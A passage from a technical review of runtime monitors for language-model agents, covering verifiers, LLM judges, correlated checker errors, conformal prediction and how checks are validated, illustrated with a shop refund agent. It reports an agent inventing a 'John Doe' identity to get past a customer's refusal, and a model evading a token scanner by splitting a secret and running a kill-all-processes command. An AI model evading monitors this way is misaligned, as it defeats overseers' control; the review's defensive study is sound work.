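The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting. (The 94% is a share of proposed actions in the paper's results section, but a share of conversations in its introduction.) According to the abstract, the success rate after an intervention was 21% in the simpler tasks and near zero in the complex shop tasks. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the design without one, which Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

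These results are weaker evidence against blocking than they first appear. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the problem. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the verifier even helped. Across all runs with a verifier, agents succeeded in 18.7% of runs with verifier rejections but no tool errors, and in 21.3% of runs with neither. Most failures after a rejection therefore probably happened because these agents were weak in general. One of the near-zero recovery figures, for GPT-OSS-20B on shop tasks, is based on only three safety rejections.

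The verifier also didn't enforce all the rules that Sah and colleagues used to judge the runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share her details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. Invented or unsupported identifiers like these appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. The verifier would have had to allow the John Doe lookup, because its prompt told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. The 94% interception rate therefore probably leaves out most of these violations.

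The study doesn't measure a strict monitor, because the software accepted rejected actions after a limit of three rejections. This had little effect on the results. Only 28 conversations reached the limit, and counting them as failures changed the success rate in just one setting, by one conversation. The token count includes the planner, so it overstates what a monitor alone would use.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low", partly because nobody has replicated the study. Their conclusion that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes goes beyond the data, because the "John Doe" run had no verifier to evade. In *RAIL Guard*, agents revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe call, but with so few revisions, the true rate of switching could be as high as 9%.

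Dantas and colleagues also suggest that blocking might derail an agent because refusals may be rare in its training data, so each one puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes. The total number of mistakes could then grow with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. No study in their review tests this.

### Agent-C: steering towards a permitted call

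Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a stricter design on the same benchmark. Their system, Agent-C, handles a tool call as follows:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. Software looks up the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. An SMT solver tests whether the run so far, with this call added, can still continue without breaking a rule.
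4. If it can, the call runs. If not, the software discards the call and has the model generate another.
5. If the attempts run out, no call runs, and the model receives an error message.

With an open model, the software can delete just the tool name or an argument and steer the model away from the rejected choice. Hosted models don't allow this, so for GPT-5 and Claude the software discarded the whole call and prompted the model again.

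Step 3 is weaker than a shield because it checks only whether some compliant continuation exists, while a shield requires one for every move the environment can make. For example, if a rule requires a receipt after each refund, Agent-C would allow the refund even when the receipt service is down.

With Agent-C, GPT-5's share of runs without a violation rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy. The success rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on shop tasks (about three more tasks) and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks (about two more).

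In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, which the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a person.

Like LeanGuard's zero forbidden calls, the 100% follows from the design of the test. It also depends on accurate records. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval in the trace, and if the agent calls it without asking the customer, the run still counts as compliant.

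### Why the two studies differ

GPT-5 is much stronger than the two models Sah and colleagues tested, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Agent-C also raised the safe success of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 11.3% to 42.1% on shop tasks. Kamath and colleagues' comparison with Qwen3-32B suggests that the quality of the check matters more than the model's strength.

| | Shop runs without a violation | Safe success, shop | Safe success, airline |
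|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| Language-model judge (DynaGuard) | 77.1% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec rules | 84.1% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

On shop tasks, the judge, which is the design most like the verifier in *The Verifier Tax*, doubled the share of runs without a violation but cut safe success by more than half. Both rule-based systems raised safe success. AgentSpec simply rejects calls that break a rule, and it did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks. Blocking therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful if the check is accurate.

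Steering adds a smaller benefit. When Kamath and colleagues replaced it with repeated prompting for Qwen3-8B, safe success on shop tasks fell from 42.1% to 36.5%, still more than three times the rate without a guard. Steering mainly reduces the number of rejected tokens the model writes, from an average of 257 per call to the agent under repeated prompting to 18.

The absolute numbers in the two studies aren't comparable. Sah and colleagues counted unsupported identifiers as violations and had a 7-billion-parameter model play the customer, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent may fail more often when the simulated customer is less coherent. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test a strict, rule-based monitor with the models, customers and violation rules from *The Verifier Tax*.

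### How retries let errors through

If a check sometimes accepts wrong outputs, every retry gives a wrong output another chance to pass. Take the check from the earlier example, which passes 5% of wrong outputs and 95% of right ones. If a share w of the agent's outputs is wrong, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95(1 − w)).

On an easy task where 20% of outputs are wrong, 1.3% of the outputs that pass the check are wrong. On a hard task where 90% of outputs are wrong, that share rises to 32%, even though the check is equally accurate. The next table shows what happens on the hard task if each attempt is independent.

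| Attempts allowed | Right output released | Wrong output released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 11.7% | 63.6% |
| Until acceptance | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

If the software makes only one attempt, it usually releases nothing, and the shop can pass the case to an employee. If it retries until the check accepts an output, it releases a wrong output about seven times as often. If it instead carried out the third proposal after three rejections, as in *The Verifier Tax*, it would release a wrong output 75% of the time.

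The shop usually doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard, but a rejection is evidence that a task is hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An output accepted on the first attempt is wrong 6% of the time, compared with 14% for one accepted on the second attempt and 23% for one accepted on the third. A pass after several failures therefore deserves less trust than an immediate one.

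Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found the same pattern in generated code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked them with a larger set of tests. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the standard tests. When accepting a wrong program did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. For weak models and harmful errors it could be zero, which means not using the model for that task.

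In practice, retries aren't independent. An agent may repeat the same rejected call, and then the extra attempts achieve little. Feedback may help the agent fix the mistake or just pass the check without fixing anything.

A proof checker avoids the problem in the table because it never accepts an invalid proof, however often a model tries. But an exact refund rule accepts any permitted amount, including wrong ones. If the agent proposes 60 euros, then 50, then 45, the monitor will accept the third call even if the customer was owed only 20. The shop can limit this by allowing one revision and then sending the case to an employee with all the rejected proposals.

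## What can be assured when there is no formal specification?

Without a formal specification, a check can at best assure an average error rate over many answers, not that a particular answer is right. The shop can prove that a refund is no larger than the price, because both are numbers in a database. It has no formula for "this advice about descaling a kettle is accurate" or "this reply helps an angry customer". For such requirements, it can ask another model to judge the answer, compare several answers to the same question, or rely on statistics from past cases.

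*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. An average accuracy of 99.9% doesn't establish whether a particular grid is right, but a short program can check any finished grid with certainty. The average also depends on which puzzles are tested. SATNet, a neural network from 2019, solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. No short program can check advice about kettles, so the shop has only averages, and they can change just as suddenly.

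### How often judges accept wrong answers

The simplest learned check is a second model that acts as judge. Recent measurements disagree about which way judges err, but two studies found that they tend to accept bad output. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students, and they recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the mistakes by the three best small judges were false accepts.

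Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers made twelve times as many false rejects as false accepts. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two GPT-6 judges looked for the mistake in 60 failed and 10 successful runs of a small agent. They found a mistake in nearly every run, including all the successful ones.

| Judge | Wrong or failed cases accepted | Right or successful cases rejected |
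|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Consensus*, student feedback | over 75% | under 4% |
| *Beyond Case Law*, legal answers | 3% | 15% |
| *Executable Prefix Values*, each GPT-6 judge | 1 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| *Executable Prefix Values*, GPT-5.5 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| *Executable Prefix Values*, OpenAI o3 | 15 of 60 | 3 of 10 |

Some of the rejections in the last three rows may be fair, since an agent can make a harmless mistake and still succeed. But a judge that rejects every run is useless as a filter.

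A lenient judge isn't much use either. Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 replies are wrong, and the judge passes 96% of right replies and 75% of wrong ones. It passes 864 right replies and 75 wrong ones, so the error rate among released replies falls only from 10% to 8%. Of the 61 replies it holds back, 36 are right.

The same judge can still help the shop estimate its average error rate. If it flags a share *a* of all replies, a share *d* of wrong ones and a share *f* of right ones, the share of wrong replies is

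(a − f) / (d − f).

Here that gives (0.061 − 0.04) / (0.25 − 0.04) = 10%, which is correct. The shop needs a sample graded by people to find *d* and *f*. The correction fails if the judge never flags anything.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found that the automatic gate for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders missed most of the agent's defects. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate reported none. In a smaller batch, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. Most of what it missed involved several turns. In one test, a customer remembers that she is allergic to dairy and then tells the agent to confirm her order anyway. To find the problem, a judge has to compare the last message with what is already in the cart.

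The judge had flagged many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. The low detection rate is therefore partly due to how the judge was connected to the gate, and it doesn't show how well a properly connected judge would do. Connecting the notes directly to the gate wouldn't have solved this, since it would have stopped 57% of the conversations.

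Judges also react to things unrelated to quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. One of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. A shop that compares two drafts can run the judge in both orders and discard any verdict that changes.

### Do judges favour their own model's answers?

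If the shop uses one model as both agent and judge, the judge may favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed the effect. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased merely for writing good answers.

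The cause is less clear. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many earlier studies mistook a judge's inability to tell which answer is better for favouritism. When a question is too hard for a model, its own answer tends to be wrong, and it may pick that answer over a better one by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. With this control, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or before.

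The control doesn't directly apply to the medical study, which has no record of which answers were right. A model that judges a drug safe will write that it is safe and later rank that answer highly, even if it doesn't favor its own writing. For the shop, the result is much the same whether or not the model favors its own writing, because the agent's mistake passes the check.

Writing style seems to contribute to self-preference too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story elements, which carry no writing style. Their self-preference disappeared in blind tests. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had made the selection. In the medical study, by contrast, revealing the models'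 names slightly reduced self-preference. Hiding the author is still an easy precaution, but it won't remove a preference that comes from style or shared beliefs.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Adding a second checker seems an obvious remedy. Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of wrong answers. The chance that both miss a wrong answer is the chance that the first misses it, times the chance that the second misses an answer the first has missed. If their errors are independent, the second number is still 5%, and both miss

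0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

But different models often miss the same errors. If the second checker misses 40% of the wrong answers that the first missed, 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% get past both, eight times as many as if their misses were independent. If it misses all of them, 5% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of wrong answers and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

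p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

With both error rates at 5%, this is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. The next table applies this formula to correlations from two studies. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data for online shops. The error rates in both studies differed from 5%, so the table's results are only illustrations.

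| Correlation between errors | Source | Wrong answers both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | independent errors | 0.25% |
| 0.25 | Gorbett and colleagues, text outputs | 1.4% |
| 0.34 | *SynthAVE*, different model families | 1.9% |
| 0.53 | *SynthAVE*, same model family | 2.8% |
| 1 | identical errors | 5% |

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

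k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. The reference verdict was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But item difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only 2.6 independent votes, although that panel outperformed each of its members.

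Checking a judge with a different kind of model doesn't necessarily catch its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Some of this agreement may reflect a convention, since both kinds of model gave lower marks than people did on most of the test sets that used graded scales.

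The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the two GPT-6 judges gave the same verdict, including the step where the mistake occurred, on 52 of 57 runs of another agent. GPT-5.5 and o3, which agreed most often among pairs from different model lines, did so on 21.

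Using a second judge from another company helps little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But pairs from different families still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and this small difference reversed with a second way of reading the activations. The judges' accuracy mattered at least as much as their families, so a team choosing a second judge should look first for accuracy and then for a different model family.

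They also propose a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The shop gives both judges a claim and its opposite, such as "vinegar is safe for this kettle" and "vinegar isn't safe for this kettle". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't reveal the rest, in which both judges accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one.

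Checking a delivery date against the order database avoids much of this, because the database's errors are mostly unrelated to a language model's errors.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The shop can also ask a single model the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary. Comparing the answers word for word doesn't work, because "you have 30 days" and "returns are open for a month" use different words but mean nearly the same thing.

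Semantic entropy, which Roytburg and colleagues credit to work by Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues in 2023 and 2024, measures variation in meaning:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness.
2. A language model groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Software computes H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

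Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return an opened kettle. Of ten answers, seven say 30 days, two say 14 days and one says she can't return it. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. The shop could send the question to an employee whenever H is above, say, 0.5.

Low entropy only means that the model is consistent. An agent that has been reading last year's policy may answer "60 days" ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. Amazon's comparison of three translations has the same weakness, and so does the judge that almost always repeated its verdict but was often wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated the correlation between votes in juries drawn from one model family at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, ten votes with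 a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes.

Generating more samples doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Kong and colleagues describe AKOrN, a neural Sudoku solver that produces 4,096 candidate solutions and votes among them. On puzzles outside its training range, it still failed about 10.5% of the time.

High entropy can also be a false alarm. Two good replies to an angry customer may differ because one offers a replacement and the other a refund, and that difference would raise the entropy. Repeated sampling therefore suits short factual answers better than advice. It also multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

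### Conformal prediction

Judges and entropy both produce a score, and the shop has to choose a threshold for it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses past cases to set a threshold that guarantees an average error rate. It works with any score, but a poor one will make the check refuse many good answers.

Suppose the shop wants to release at most 20% of wrong answers. Employees have found nine wrong answers in past conversations, and a judge has given each a score for how trustworthy it looks, from 0 to 100:

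12, 18, 25, 31, 40, 46, 55, 63, 82.

With n past scores and an allowed rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 63. The shop releases an answer only if its score is above 63.

The guarantee comes from ranking the nine old wrong answers and one new one by score. If the new answer is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It scores above 63 only if it has one of the top two ranks, which happens with probability 2/10 = 20%. Ties can only make the rule stricter.

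For α = 10%, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 82. For α = 5%, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the shop couldn't release anything. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 wrong answers.

The rule assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this assumption. If it holds, then over many repetitions of collecting nine wrong answers, setting a threshold and receiving one more wrong answer, the check releases that last answer at most 20% of the time on average.

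This is a much weaker guarantee than "80% of released answers are correct". If the check releases 20% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, 4% of released answers are wrong when the agent errs 10% of the time, and 78% are wrong when it errs 90% of the time.

The average can also hide poor results for one group of customers. Suppose nine in ten wrong answers concern returns and the rest concern warranties. If the check releases 10% of the wrong answers about returns and all of those about warranties, it still releases only 19% overall (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%), which is below 20%. The shop can set a separate threshold for each topic, but it then needs enough wrong answers on each topic to set it.

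Finally, with only nine scores, chance fairly often produces a poor threshold. There is about a 7% probability that the threshold lets through more than 40% of wrong answers. With 999 scores, the true rate would usually be between 17.5% and 22.5%.

The shop can instead limit false rejects by applying the same rule to the scores of correct answers. Conformal prediction most commonly returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. This suits a question such as which of 40 products a customer means, because the agent can ask her to choose when the set contains more than one.

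### When customers or models change

Suppose the supplier updates the agent's model, and the new version makes the same mistakes in more confident prose. The judge now scores every wrong answer 15 points higher. The nine old wrong answers would score 27, 33, 40, 46, 55, 61, 70, 78 and 97, so three would pass the threshold of 63 instead of one, and nothing in the software would report a problem.

New customers can have the same effect. If the shop starts selling phones, its scores for wrong answers about kettles can't be used to predict how convincing wrong answers about phones will look. An agent that rewrites a rejected reply until it passes also breaks the assumption, because the replies that reach the customer are no longer a fair sample of what the agent writes.

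There are several extensions for changing data, each of which needs something extra:

- **Weighting** counts each old case according to how much more common such cases have become. The shop has to know or estimate the change.
- **Robust thresholds** allow for any change up to a chosen size. If up to 10% of wrong answers may be of an entirely new kind, and all of those might pass, the old threshold guarantees only 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%. To get back to 20%, the shop must set the threshold for α = 11%, which gives 82.
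- **Adaptive thresholds** become stricter after each released error and looser after each correct decision. They keep the long-run average near the target even as the data change, but only if someone keeps finding out which answers were wrong.

Ferrando suggests monitors of this kind for language models because unfamiliar prompts and attacks constantly change the models' inputs. None of the extensions covers an arbitrary change without new information about errors.

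Conformal prediction can also support rules about the order of events. Suppose the agent must answer each request within ten events. The margin of a run is 10 minus its longest wait, so a negative margin is a violation. Partway through a run, a program predicts the final margin. On nine past runs, the predicted margin minus the true margin was −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 events. The eighth smallest value is 3, so with α = 20%, the true margin is at least the prediction minus 3 in at least 80% of runs. If the program predicts a margin of 2, the lower bound is −1, so the monitor issues a warning.

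The calibration uses whole runs because the events within one run depend on each other. If the monitor makes a prediction after every event, the shop has to calibrate with the largest error in each run. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only one of the predictions.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

Another way to look ahead is to learn how an agent usually behaves. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do this with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Their system, ProbGuard, works as follows:

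1. An expert chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination is a state.
2. Software records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state.
3. It turns the counts into probabilities. It adds 1 to the count of every possible step, so that a step the agent hasn't yet taken doesn't get a probability of zero.
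4. While the agent runs, a model checker computes the chance of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one.
5. If this chance falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

For example, suppose it is unsafe for a household robot to leave a lit stove alone for more than ten minutes. When the robot is beside the lit stove, it next turns the stove off with probability 0.8 and walks out with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays away too long. Let a be the chance of an unsafe outcome from beside the stove and b the chance from outside. Then

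a = 0.2b and b = 0.5 + 0.5a,

so b is about 0.56 and a about 0.11. The chance of staying safe is 89% beside the stove and 44% outside. With θ = 0.7, ProbGuard warns the robot as soon as it walks out, and with θ = 0.9 it warns while the robot is still beside the stove.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this with simulated household tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

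| Response when the predicted safety is below θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning reduced unsafe runs by 65% and kept about 80% of the completed tasks. It worked much better than stopping the agent at the same threshold, because the agent could turn off the stove and continue. Still, at least 38% of the warned runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task.

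The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains neural networks and ordinary code but no language model. ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven dangerous scenarios. The lead time of the warnings and the number of false alarms on safe drives both depended on θ.

| Threshold θ | Longest average warning | Shortest average warning | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
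| 0.3 | 15.84 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 23.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 38.66 seconds | 0.77 seconds | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning therefore came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive, and a monitor that always raises an alarm can warn arbitrarily early. At the only setting without false alarms, the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios, which leaves time for little more than braking.

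With enough recorded runs, the chance of a violation that ProbGuard computes is within 10 percentage points of the true chance, with 95% confidence. This statistical guarantee would require 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household models. The experiments used 30 runs per model, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results.

The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. A shop might track only whether the agent has quoted an amount and whether the customer has confirmed. If customers who have already complained twice are more likely to get an improper refund, the computed probability will be wrong no matter how many runs the shop records, because these facts don't include complaints. A new model version behaves differently, so the shop would have to record new runs after each update.

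### Computing the probability of an output

ProbGuard estimates its probabilities from recorded runs, but a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses these probabilities directly. PCTL is a temporal logic with probabilities, and it can express questions such as how likely a text is to contain a gendered word within the next five tokens.

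The tool starts from a prompt and builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum. It groups all other tokens into a single branch that it doesn't explore. A second program scores each text, for example for gendered words, and a model checker adds up the probabilities of the texts that satisfy the formula.

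For the prompt "The player won because", the tool found a 3.65% chance that Mistral-7B would produce text with a male slant within five tokens, and a 0.30% chance of a female slant. At each step, it kept tokens up to 80% of the probability, with a maximum of 15 tokens. The result is exact for texts made from these tokens. But if each step keeps 80%, five steps keep 0.8⁵ = 33%, and less where 15 tokens don't reach 80%. Anywhere from none to all of the other texts might have a male slant, so 3.65% is only a lower limit.

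The method is too slow for a live conversation. That one question produced a tree with 255,085 states and took over 13 hours. Gross and colleagues never looked more than ten tokens ahead, and their models had at most 7 billion parameters. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many suppliers don't provide in full. It could suit a component that gives very short answers, such as one that labels a message "confirmed" or "not confirmed", but in that case the shop can read the probability of each label without a model checker.

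### Small changes to the input

A reply that depends on a typing error or on the choice between two synonyms is hard to trust, even if nobody knows the right answer. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their prompt with words such as "athlete" and "contestant", and the chance of a male slant changed considerably. Ferrando describes a statistical monitor by Levy and colleagues that estimates, while the system runs, how stable an output is under such small changes (its robustness).

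In the simplest version of this check, software rewords the customer's message many times without changing its meaning, and the agent makes a decision on each version. If all 30 versions lead to the same decision, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such rewordings would change it, because if 10% did, the chance of 30 matching decisions would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 versions, all with the same decision. That may be worthwhile before the shop refuses a large claim, but probably not for every message.

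The estimate covers only the kinds of changes that the software makes. If the software corrects spelling and swaps synonyms, the estimate doesn't apply to customers who write in another language. Some rewordings may also change the meaning by accident, in which case a different decision is right. Attackers also choose their wording deliberately, and one who can keep trying may find a version that leads to an improper refund, even if only one in 10,000 does.

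## How are the checks themselves validated, and what is known from real use?

A team validates a check by running it first on cases with known correct verdicts, then on live traffic before it can block anything. Both steps can reveal mistakes in the specification as well as in the monitor. There is little public evidence from real use, and it comes mostly from coding agents and mostly from the companies that sell them.

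### Reviewing and testing the rules

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a refund policy that doesn't match its written requirement. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar policy below it contains the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. A monitor could be proven to enforce this policy perfectly and still deny a refund that the requirement allows.

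An expert who compares each rule with the sentence it came from may notice the difference. The expert needs to know the returns policy better than the logic. They also have to check that each sentence in the written policy is covered by a rule, because reading the rules alone won't reveal a missing one.

Test cases catch mistakes that people overlook when they read a rule. Each rule needs at least one case just inside the limit, one just outside it and one with a missing fact. For the shop's 30-day limit, these could be an order on day 30, one on day 31 and one with no delivery date. Someone has to work out the expected verdicts from the written policy. If the model that wrote the rule also writes the tests, it may put the same mistake in both.

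Software can find some faults without test cases. AWS offers a service that drafts Cedar policies from plain English and uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that are too permissive, too restrictive or invalid. It might well miss the $500 mistake, because that mistake affects only one amount.

### Traces that the monitor must catch

Rules about the order of events have to be tested on whole traces. The team can start with the trace of a correct refund and make one change at a time. Suppose a customer paid 45 euros for order 5127. The agent looked up the order and offered 40 euros, the customer accepted, and the agent refunded 40 euros.

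| Change to the correct trace | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete the customer's confirmation | block the refund |
| Move the confirmation after the refund | block the refund |
| Insert a new offer of 25 euros after the confirmation | block the refund |
| Change the order number in the refund to 5172 | block the refund |
| Replace "yes" with "yes, but wasn't it 45?" | block the refund |
| Repeat the refund | allow the first, block the second |
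| Look up the order twice | allow the refund |
| Raise both the offer and the refund to 45 euros | allow the refund |

The last two changes are harmless, so they test for false rejects. The change to the customer's reply tests the software that turns chat messages into events, while most of the others test the rule. Seeing which test fails therefore helps to locate the fault.

Such tests cover only the mistakes that people anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that encountered a scanner for authentication tokens, the secret strings that give access to a service. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Few testers would have tried this before the model did it. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from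 the failures it had observed.

### Replaying old runs and logging without blocking

Replaying recorded traces shows how a check would have handled real cases. Replay takes few resources, and an exact monitor gives the same result every time. But the traces may lack events that the rule depends on, like the missing approvals in the AgentDojo replay, and they can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

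OpenAI therefore recreated the environments in which its model had misbehaved and let the model run again under a new monitor, which follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI reports, without giving counts, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out. The model didn't always repeat the misbehavior, so a replay without an incident doesn't prove that the monitor works.

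The next step is to run the check on live traffic without letting it block anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to do this for Cedar policies. The software evaluates every request as if the policy were in force but only logs the decision. Developers can test one new rule this way while the others stay in force, or observe all of them together, which AWS recommends before turning on enforcement for the first time. During the test, the shop still needs employees or an older rule to approve refunds.

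Reading the logged refusals reveals false rejects but not false accepts. Suppose the monitor would have refused 100 of 10,000 proposed refunds, and employees find that 60 of those 100 were improper. They then check a random 300 of the 9,900 refunds that passed and find none improper. Up to about 1% of the 9,900, or 99 refunds, could still be improper. The monitor may therefore have caught anywhere from 38% (60 of 159) to all of the improper refunds.

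### How many cases a rare failure needs

The same arithmetic limits any claim that violations are rare. If n independent cases show no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%.

| Upper bound to support | Cases needed with no violation | Cases needed with one violation |
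|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A shop with 200 refunds a day would need 150 days to collect 30,000 cases. At two minutes per case, an employee would need 1,000 hours to check whether each refund was proper. The cases also have to be independent. Replaying 30 orders ten times each doesn't give 300 independent cases, because the agent may handle each order the same way every time.

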